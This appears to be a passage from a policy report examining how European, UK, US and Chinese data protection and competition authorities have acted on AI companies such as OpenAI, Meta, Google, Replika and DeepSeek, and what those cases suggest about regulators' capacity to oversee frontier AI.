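One week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 member states had not sent an implementing law to parliament, and 13 had not announced their authorities. According to Pinto, only Denmark and Lithuania finished on time. Late states risk infringement proceedings, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025 and, according to Euronews (2025), presented itself as one of the few states ready to enforce the Act.

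Progress then slowed. In *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, Króliński (2026) counted nine states that had officially designated their authorities by early 2026. In March the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight. On 17 June 2026, a tracker kept by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute still showed nine states with both kinds of authority in place. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or just one kind of authority, and six had appointed nobody.

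*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) has the most recent count, from September 2026. Its database covers 72 bodies in 30 countries, the EU's 27 plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Twenty countries spread the work across existing authorities, eight concentrated it in one main body, and two had no defined arrangement. The database seems to count some planned arrangements as settled, because it puts Austria, Belgium and Estonia in the concentrated group, and none of them had appointed an authority by June. They may have done so over the summer, but the bodies it lists for Austria and Belgium are the same ones that the June tracker listed as only expected. The database also looks incomplete, because it contains 41 market surveillance authorities, while the 14 designs that Pinto studied had 70 between them. The split between the two models is probably more reliable than the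 totals.

A state that met the 2025 deadline may still lack a supervisor for rules that take effect later. Denmark met the deadline, but its government needed a further law to supervise the Act's transparency rules, which cover things like labelling deepfakes. The bill lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. The Danish newspaper B.T., in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), reported that the rules took effect that August with no Danish authority in charge of them.

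### New bodies and old ones

The table shows where nine states stood in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. "Complete" means the state had named both kinds of authority.

| State | Main market surveillance authority | New or existing | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency | New, set up in 2023 | Agency in place; notifying authority only in a draft law |
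| Poland | Commission on Development and Safety of AI | New | Bill through the lower house |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Existing | Complete |
| Ireland | 15 sectoral bodies | Existing, with a new coordinating office planned | Complete |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Existing | Complete |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Existing | Complete |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Existing | Bill awaiting parliament |
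| France | Several bodies, with the consumer protection directorate coordinating | Existing | Bill proposed |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Existing | Bill pending since December 2024 |

Spain had a specialist regulator earlier than anyone else because it set up its agency before the AI Act became law, but almost a year after the deadline it still lacked one piece of the legal framework. Poland's bill passed the lower house ten months after the deadline.

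Poland chose to build a new regulator mostly because of staffing. In its impact assessment, the government argued that AI specialists are scarce and that a dozen agencies would waste money competing for them. The finance ministry then objected to the cost. Earlier drafts had given the new commission its own bureau, but the February 2026 draft put its staff inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Króliński points out that the commission is supposed to be independent of that ministry. The commission also has members from the existing regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms.

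Hungary went further in the same direction. In 2024 its government planned to give all the work to a new AI council, but a 2025 decree assigned enforcement to a minister and an existing accreditation authority and gave the council only an advisory role. Both cases fit the argument that set-up costs favour existing agencies. Ireland has moved the other way, first giving the work to 15 existing bodies and then planning a new office to coordinate them.

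None of the nine complete states had built its main authority for the purpose, but this is weak evidence that new bodies take longer. Only Spain and Poland built new ones, and if the nine complete states were a random draw from the 27, both would be left out about 44% of the time. Many states that reused existing bodies were also late.

### Were states with stronger regulators quicker?

The transfer hypothesis is about the quality of oversight, which these counts do not measure. There appears to be no published statistical test of whether states with stronger regulators at least named their authorities sooner, and no agreed measure of a regulator's strength on which to base one.

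The pattern gives the hypothesis little support. The nine complete states in June 2026 were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, which all have well-established regulators, were not among them. The data protection authorities of Ireland and Luxembourg have imposed some of the largest GDPR fines, yet only Ireland was complete. Population seems to be a better predictor. Eight of the nine have fewer than ten million people, compared with seven of the other 18. Small states may have fewer agencies to choose from, although Estonia, with about 1.4 million people and a reputation for digital government, had made no appointments.

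Pinto gives three reasons for delay: disputes over how to divide the powers, slow legislatures, and politics, such as Germany's early election in 2025. In France the argument between authorities reportedly lasted months. If that is typical, strong existing agencies might even slow a government down, because each can claim the powers for itself. Naming an authority is also a legal formality, as easy to complete with a weak regulator as with a strong one.

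The twenty-jurisdiction mapping comes closest to a test across countries. Schwab and colleagues gave each country a score that combined economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, AI governance and participation in international AI bodies. France scored highest, at 8.15 out of 10, and Kenya lowest, at 3.42. They concluded that the score predicts very little about the rules a country produces. Japan ranks third and has no binding provisions, while Brazil ranks twelfth and has 18, more than any other country in the sample.

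The country lists come without a statistical test, but they allow a rough one. Six of the nine highest-scoring countries have at least one binding provision of their own, compared with four of the ten lowest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in four. If the AI Act counts as French and German law, which legally it is, the top group rises to eight of nine, and chance would produce the gap only about one time in 25. A result that depends so much on one coding decision is weak evidence. The score also measures a country's overall weight more than its regulators, and it awards points for having an AI regulator and an AI law, so it already includes part of what it would be used to predict.

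The number of binding provisions is also a poor measure of oversight. The UK has 12, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

### What four jurisdictions can show

A more basic problem with comparing the EU, the UK, the US and China is that rankings of only four cases can agree by chance. Suppose a researcher ranks the four by the strength of their older regulators, and then by how well they oversee frontier AI. Four items have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. Three other orders differ from a perfect match only by swapping two neighbours, so a match at least that close would occur by chance four times in 24, or one in six.

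A perfect match by chance becomes more likely if the researcher can choose what to rank. Data protection, competition and product safety could each put the four jurisdictions in a different order. If those orders were independent, the chance that at least one matched perfectly would be 1 − (23/24)³, or about 12%. Ranking the jurisdictions separately on each of the four tests of oversight as well gives 12 comparisons and raises the chance to about 40%. The rankings are surely related, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 4% for a single ranking. The EU and the UK also share a legal history, so they are not two fully separate cases.

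For these four, applying the four tests to individual cases is therefore more useful than ranking.

A few more jurisdictions would make a statistical test possible. Five can be ranked in 120 ways and six in 720. To pass the conventional 5% test, a correlation between two measures has to reach about 0.95 with four cases, but only about 0.38 with 27, the number of EU member states. The member states are the obvious group to test once their authorities have enforcement records to compare, partly because they all apply the same AI Act. But the Act reserves oversight of general-purpose models for the Commission, so even a clear result would only show how well national regulators handle products built with AI.

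## Data protection authorities and AI companies

Enforcement cases are better evidence of what regulators achieve than counts of who has the job, and Europe's data protection authorities have the longest record of enforcement against AI companies. Italy's authority blocked the chatbot Replika in February 2023, two and a half years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. These cases are a fairly direct test of the transfer hypothesis, because the authorities already had investigators and legal powers, including the power to impose large fines, when chatbots became popular.

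### How the GDPR applies to a model

A developer that trains a model on web pages and social media posts collects information about millions of people, so it needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for using personal data. Developers that scrape the web cannot ask everybody for consent, so they usually rely on another basis, "legitimate interests". They then have to show that the interest is lawful and real, that they need the data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. Removing names from the data, or letting people object before training starts, makes the last of these easier to show.

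The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but language models can produce plausible text that is false. The Polish authority opened an investigation after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error.

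Erasure raises a similar problem. A developer can delete a person's data from its training set, but a model already trained on it has no single record to remove. The developer can filter the model's answers or retrain the model at great expense.

Whether these rights apply to the model itself depends on whether it contains personal data. The Hamburg authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not, because it stores numerical relationships between fragments of words. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for a common position. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the Board said authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The authority must consider every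 method someone would be reasonably likely to use, and the developer must document its evidence, such as the results of attempted extraction.

The European Data Protection Board has said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach can affect the model's later use, and another company that deploys it should check how the developer built it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. The Board also said that an authority could order a developer to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. No European authority is known to have ordered this for a large language model.

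A developer that makes a model very good at keeping personal data private largely removes it from data protection authorities' jurisdiction, however dangerous the model's other abilities are. Data protection law probably comes closest to addressing a frontier risk when a model's weights contain personal data, because the GDPR's security rules then apply to the weights and the developer might have to report their theft within 72 hours.

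### The one-stop-shop

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. That authority investigates and drafts a decision, the others can object, and the European Data Protection Board settles disputes. Meta, Google and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most large cases against American technology companies. Other authorities can still adopt emergency measures or handle purely local matters. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can pursue it separately.

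Enforcement under the rule has been slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved (quoted in Siegmann and Anderljung). Two years later the group still described enforcement in major EU-wide cases as paralysed (ICCL, 2023). An Irish inquiry into Meta took from April 2019 to September 2024 to reach a final decision.

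In the working paper *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford law student, traces the delays to several causes. Authorities used an information system designed for monitoring other markets, handled complaints under different national procedures, and sometimes took months to send files to Ireland. The Irish authority was also short of money, receiving €1.6 million in extra funding for 2020, less than a third of what it had requested.

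The other authorities can make an outcome stricter, but this takes time. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta began to justify targeted advertising as part of its contract with users. The Irish authority was initially willing to accept this, but other authorities objected. The Board overruled the Irish draft decision, and Ireland fined Meta €390 million in January 2023.

A regulation that the EU adopted in late 2025, and that applies from April 2027, gives lead authorities 15 months to submit a draft decision and allows a 12-month extension for complex cases. Even 15 months is long in AI, since a developer can release several models in that time.

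### Italy and OpenAI

The Italian authority, usually called the Garante, opened its case against OpenAI on its own initiative, in response to press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755*, 2024). Ten days after the bug, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took a list of measures, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month.

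By then, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added a way to opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Given the timing, the ban very likely caused these changes. According to the same article, European investigations also helped push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe, but this is more doubtful because OpenAI had formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban.

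The Garante obtained information more slowly. It sent OpenAI questions on 4 April and 6 October 2023, and the company took 45 days to answer each time. In November 2024, 19 months after the ban, the authority concluded that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a lawful basis, had told people too little about its use of their data and had launched without age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to the authority or run an information campaign the authority had ordered in 2023. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. In those 19 months OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and its first reasoning model.

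On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was entitled to open a case. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became the lead authority. The Garante sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered complete. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision.

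Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the ruling leaves nobody able to act on OpenAI's conduct at launch, because the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which came later. On their reading, a company could make every pending case collapse by setting up a subsidiary a month before a fine. The risk is real, since the judgment does not explain how Ireland acquires power over breaches that ended before 2024. But the court noted that other national authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, which suggests they thought Ireland could take the cases. The Court of Justice of the EU could settle the question if a national court refers it.

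OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision, so the 2023 changes did not depend on the ruling. By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations.

### Italy's cases against Replika and DeepSeek

Replika, run by the American company Luka, is a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, blocked it in February 2023 because of the risks to children, and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. According to *AI*, the Garante's announcement of the fine, Luka had no age checks at the time of the block, although it said that it excluded minors, and had not identified a lawful basis for processing personal data. Luka had since added an age check, but the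 Garante tested it and found it still deficient. Luka's appeal was pending in May 2025.

At the same time, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the chatbot. It asked for the company's risk assessments, the types of data used and any steps taken to anonymise the data. These questions go further into a model's development than those in most data protection cases, but they all concern personal data. Luka is also much smaller than the frontier developers.

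The case against DeepSeek was the quickest. The Garante asked the Chinese company for information on 28 January 2025, and the next day its app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) reported. DeepSeek replied on 30 January that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Techzine's *Italy blocks Chinese DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. The Garante considered the reply wholly insufficient and banned the company from processing Italian users' data the same day.

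The ban was still in force in March 2026, but it achieved little for frontier AI oversight. The authority learned almost nothing from the company. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that people in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website on the day of the order, although the company was restricting new sign-ups because of cyberattacks. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its model, so anyone in Italy could run a copy without sending the company any data. Because DeepSeek had no EU establishment, about a dozen European authorities were investigating it separately in mid-2026.

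AI is a small part of the work of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) lists 4,288 complaints and nearly 146,000 reports handled in 2025, as well as 130 inspections and 506 corrective measures or penalties. Much of its work concerned telemarketing, health records and workplace surveillance. The Garante collected just over €37 million in penalties that year, so the OpenAI fine would have equalled about 40% of the total.

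### Clearview and the problem of collecting a fine

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs taken from the internet. It does not develop frontier models, but its case shows what happens when a foreign company refuses to cooperate. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Slaughter and May, a British law firm, put the total fines across the UK and Europe at more than €90 million by June 2025.

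None of the authorities is known to have collected its fine from Clearview. France added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied with the original order. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. A larger maximum fine would not help much, because Clearview has no European assets or revenue to seize.

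In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned both measures in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's service helped its clients monitor people in the UK, but held that the processing fell outside the scope of the law because the clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. More than three years after the fine, the courts had settled little beyond the question of jurisdiction.

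### Ireland, Meta and X

In June 2024 Meta was about to train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It agreed to pause after intensive discussions with the Irish authority, which then asked the Board for the opinion on AI models. Meanwhile, Meta gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. Training began in May 2025, almost a year later than planned.

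The authority obtained all this without a formal order, so the test on appeals does not apply. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training under the revised plan, but the court refused in May 2025 after finding no breach of the GDPR in a provisional review. The Irish intervention therefore seems to have led Meta to a plan that could survive a first legal challenge.

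In August 2024 the Irish authority applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X suspended the processing and agreed in September to make the suspension permanent, so the case ended without a ruling. The authority opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, and Grok's sexualised images later led to further investigations.

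### Snap and the UK regulator

My AI is a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, using technology from OpenAI. In October 2023 the UK data protection regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice, alleging that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including children aged 13 to 17. Snap wrote a more thorough risk assessment, which the regulator accepted in May 2024. It closed the case without a fine or a final order, and the chatbot remained available throughout. The regulator made Snap examine its product more carefully, but the duty fell on Snap as the company that deployed the model, and OpenAI did not have to change anything.

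The UK regulator also held talks with Meta, which paused its plan to train AI on British users' posts in June 2024 and announced in September that it would go ahead. Meta did not start using EU users' posts until the following spring.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI | Answers about data use | Ban in 10 days, fine in 19 months | Court annulled the fine | Notice, opt-out and age checks |
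| Italy and Replika | Answers about data use; questions on training followed | Fine 26 months after the block | Appeal pending in May 2025 | Age checks, still deficient |
| Italy and DeepSeek | Almost none | Ban in two days | In force in March 2026 | App left Italian stores |
| Europe and Clearview | Little | First fine in 2022, two years after press reports | Fines apparently uncollected; UK case unfinished | Little in Europe |
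| Ireland and Meta | Training plans and safeguards | Pause before training began | No formal order | Training delayed and redesigned |
| Ireland and X | Not public | Settlement in about a month | Undertaking, no ruling | Stopped using the posts |
| UK and Snap | New risk assessment | About seven months | No final order | Better risk assessment |

The authorities changed companies' behaviour most when they could block something a company wanted to do soon, such as OpenAI's return to Italy or the start of Meta's training. The fines came much later and achieved little. Large fines can also be overturned on appeal in ordinary data protection cases. Days before the OpenAI judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

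Ireland and Italy complicate the transfer hypothesis, because the country with less experience of imposing fines had more effect on AI training. Zhou reports that European authorities imposed 2,208 fines from May 2018 to May 2021. Germany, Spain and Italy accounted for just over half of them, while Ireland and Luxembourg were among seven authorities with fewer than ten each. Yet Ireland delayed and reshaped the training of a leading developer's models, which Italy did not. Ireland's greater effect probably has more to do with jurisdiction than skill, since Meta and X had their European headquarters in Dublin and Irish courts could reach them easily.

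Data protection authorities have a stronger record of changing companies' conduct than of sanctioning them, which gives the transfer hypothesis some support. They could act on chatbots before any AI law applied because they already had powers to demand documents and halt processing. The cases also fit the misfit hypothesis. The authorities asked about lawful bases, children's ages and privacy notices, and none of the seven cases depended on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

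The cases leave out companies that complied quietly and any settlements that never became public. In a study of workplace data, Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, found that Ireland's data protection authority received many more complaints than it issued formal decisions. Informal settlements or stalled cases might explain the gap, but the authority publishes too little to tell.

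### Enforcement data across the EU

Joanna Mazur, Claudio Novelli and Choińska used enforcement data from across the EU to study what role data protection authorities should have under the AI Act. In her summary of the study, *What should be the role of DPAs*, Mazur concludes that these authorities are well suited to overseeing high-risk AI systems. She writes that most of them already have experience of cases about automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan.

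An authority's past cases are reasonable evidence of how well it can regulate the systems they cover, but weaker evidence about frontier models. An authority that has investigated a credit-scoring program has practised much of the work the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which include credit and recruitment software. Handling a case also shows only that an authority has tried, and one with many cases could still be slow or lose in court.

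Zhou compares the enforcement systems of the GDPR and the AI Act instead of counting AI cases. She expects national enforcement of the AI Act to have the same problems as the GDPR's, because it also relies on authorities with different budgets, procedures and expertise. In a 2022 report from the European Data Protection Board, 77% of data protection authorities said their budgets were insufficient. The AI Act also has no one-stop-shop for high-risk systems, so a company might have to deal with several national authorities at once.

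She is more optimistic about the rules for general-purpose models. Only the Commission enforces them, so national authorities cannot reach conflicting decisions or pass files back and forth. That should remove one cause of delay, but nobody else can use those powers if the Commission is slow or reluctant. The Garante could not have banned ChatGPT if only the Commission had had the power to do so.

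Zhou also describes the AI Act's fines as heavier than the GDPR's. That is true for prohibited practices, where the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR. But the maximum for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. A data protection authority can therefore threaten a frontier developer with a larger fine over its training data than the Commission can for violations of the AI Act's rules on dangerous models.

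### Should these authorities enforce the AI Act?

In 2024, data protection authorities asked to supervise high-risk AI systems, arguing that they had already dealt with AI's effects on fundamental rights (EDPB, 2024; CNIL, the French authority, *Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*, 2024). They are also independent of government, unlike ministries. Pinto's count of national designs showed that only some governments agreed to give them the role.

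Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, told a working group of the European Parliament that data protection authorities keep all their existing powers whatever role a government gives them, and can act on AI systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. He is the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, and the AI Act also made him their market surveillance authority. His early enforcement was gentle. Before the ban on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, he asked the institutions to check their own systems, and none reported a prohibited practice. This is weak evidence of compliance because the institutions assessed themselves.

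The most practical objection to having data protection authorities enforce the AI Act is that they lack money and staff. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found in 2024 that these shortages had persisted for 14 years while the authorities' tasks had grown. Longinidou, in *Are Data Protection Authorities the new AI Market Surveillance Authorities?*, adds that the extra role could blur the line between the AI Act and data protection law. An authority that approves a system's safety paperwork might later have to judge whether the same system misused personal data. Partly for this reason, Wiewiórowski set up a separate AI unit in his office as European Data Protection Supervisor, but a small national authority may not have enough people to do the same.

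A more basic objection is that these authorities' powers cover only personal data. They have no obvious ground for demanding test results on cyberattacks or for delaying a release because a model evades its monitors. The EU training text *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* treats data protection law and the AI Act as complementary, with the AI Act addressing risks specific to AI. Staff could learn to evaluate models, but the authorities would still need the legal power to act on what they found.

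The argument matters little for frontier models, because the Commission already supervises them. But training a frontier model can breach both the AI Act and the GDPR, and it is not yet settled how the Commission and the data protection authorities will work together.

*The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime* (Mazur, July 2026) found that nothing in the AI Act directly ensures that data protection authorities and the AI Office tell each other when they open a case on a general-purpose model. It proposes a mandatory notification procedure, which would reduce the risk of contradictory decisions. Notification would also help safety, because an authority examining how a model memorises its training data could find a security weakness that the AI Office needs to know about. Without such a procedure, cooperation depends on the general duty of EU and national bodies to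 assist each other, and on how the Court of Justice interprets that duty.

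## Competition authorities and AI companies

Data protection authorities can question a developer only about personal data, but competition authorities can demand contracts, internal emails and plans for unreleased products if these bear on how a market works. Competition authorities also impose some of the largest fines in any field of regulation. If the transfer hypothesis is right, they should be among the best overseers of frontier AI.

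### What competition powers cover

A competition authority can investigate suspected breaches, review mergers and carry out market studies, which examine a whole industry without accusing anybody. It can fine a company that refuses to produce documents or answer questions, and after finding a breach it can order the company to change its conduct. The UK now has its own version of the EU's Digital Markets Act.

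Competition law has no standard for model safety, so an official who read in a developer's emails that a new model could help plan a cyberattack could not use that law to delay the release. Competition law comes closest to dealing with safety when rivals agree to limit safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. An agreement between AI developers to do only the minimum testing could be illegal on the same ground.

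Competition enforcement could also make safety oversight harder. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, treats competition law as an indirect way to govern AI because it spreads power among more companies. A state can monitor a few large companies more easily than many small ones, although large companies are better placed to capture their regulator. Successful enforcement might therefore leave the AI Office with more developers to monitor.

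### The EU: Meta's terms for rival chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that connect their software to WhatsApp, banning every general-purpose AI assistant except its own from 15 January 2026. The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned Meta in February that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while a case continues. Meta let rivals back in March, but for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

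The Commission can impose interim measures only if it shows an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It had used the power only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Explaining the second use, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that slow action by authorities might have let dominant companies entrench themselves in earlier digital markets (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

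The order had quick effects. Poke, a small rival assistant, announced its return two days later, and ChatGPT returned on 13 July, though only in the European Economic Area, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reported. It was also unusually easy to obey because Meta only had to restore its earlier terms.

Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The appeal is a risk for the Commission because in 2001 the same court suspended interim measures the Commission had imposed on IMS Health, a data company.

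The case is some evidence against the power hypothesis, because a foreign authority changed the conduct of a large American company within months. But half of the complainants were American AI companies, so the Commission was not opposing American business as a whole.

### The EU: Google and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission specify what each platform it covers, known as a "gatekeeper", must do to comply. On 16 July 2026, less than six months after opening the proceedings, the Commission adopted two such decisions on Google. The first requires Google to let rival AI assistants use Android features that its own Gemini uses, so that a user could summon a competitor's assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. The second requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search. According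 to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the data sharing starts in January 2027 and the Android changes in July 2027.

Of these competition cases, the Android decision comes closest to model safety. An assistant that can read a user's screen and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if hijacked. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis of the final text, explains that only certified assistants can use five of the most valuable features. Google, or a body it approves, runs the certification and may check whether a rival's assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". If Google has consistent evidence of serious harm to users, it can also suspend a certified assistant.

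This lets Google judge the safety of its competitors' products. In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to give a gatekeeper that kind of discretion. The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. It also warns that such vague conditions will be hard to supervise because nobody can test them automatically.

Google has appealed against both decisions, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The procedure does not allow fines, but the Commission can bring a separate case for non-compliance. It did so over other duties under the Act, and fined Google €890 million a week after the AI decisions.

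### The UK: a review, five deals and new powers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began work on AI earlier than most competition authorities. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models, and in September it proposed principles for the market, such as continued access to data and computing power. It left safety, copyright and privacy to other bodies. In an April 2024 update, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia.

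The CMA then examined five deals and blocked none. Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside the CMA's powers partly because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. Google's investment in Anthropic and Microsoft's in Mistral did not qualify for investigation either. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, the CMA treated the move as a merger but cleared it. The CMA took from December 2023 to March 2025 to decide that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It accepted that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but found that this influence had not become control.

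The UK's experienced competition authority examined the ownership of three leading AI developers and required no changes. This is largely because the legal tests measure turnover, market share and control, so a developer with small British sales can fall outside them however capable its models are.

Since January 2025 the CMA has also had powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, including the AI-written summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of those summaries without disappearing from ordinary search results.

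### The US: a study of partnerships and the Google remedies

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without alleging a violation. The staff report, published a year later, described contracts that gave the cloud companies a share of the developers' revenue, rights to be consulted on decisions and access to sensitive technical information. The contracts also required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. Staff warned that these terms could make it costly for a developer to switch and could limit other companies' access to chips and engineers. The FTC is not known to have issued an enforcement order as a result.

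The Google search case had more effect on the AI market. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In his September 2025 remedies decision, he barred exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. He declined to order a sale of Chrome. The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

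### China: chip cases during a trade dispute

In December 2024 China's State Administration for Market Regulation opened a case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but US export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips there. On 15 September 2025, while American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. It opened a case against Qualcomm, another American chipmaker, the following month. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

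The timing suggests that these cases served trade policy at least as much as competition, which fits the power hypothesis. The cases affect frontier AI only through the supply of hardware.

### The four tests applied

| Case | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Meta | Reasons for the ban and the fee | Interim order in about six months | Appealed in August 2026 | Rivals back on WhatsApp in Europe |
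| EU and Google | Workings of Android and search data | Under six months | Appealed by late September 2026 | Due from 2027 |
| UK and AI partnerships | Terms of the deals | 15 months for Microsoft and OpenAI | None imposed | None known |
| US study of partnerships | Contracts and business data | 12 months | None imposed | None known |
| US and Google search | Trial evidence | Nearly five years from suit to remedies | Appealed in early 2026 | End of exclusive deals, including for Gemini |
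| China and Nvidia | Not public | Preliminary finding in nine months | No final decision known | None known |

The Commission's handling of Meta is the best support so far for the transfer hypothesis. The Commission used a power from 2003 to affect an AI market within months, even though the company is headquartered abroad. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, a temporary order achieved more than a full investigation would have in the same time. But every measure concerned who could sell what to whom, and no court has yet ruled on the EU's orders.

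### Whether the knowledge reached safety bodies

Competition authorities have seen documents that safety bodies would like to see. The American study covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, including some on computing power and the sharing of technical information. No authority is publicly known to have passed such material to the people who test models.

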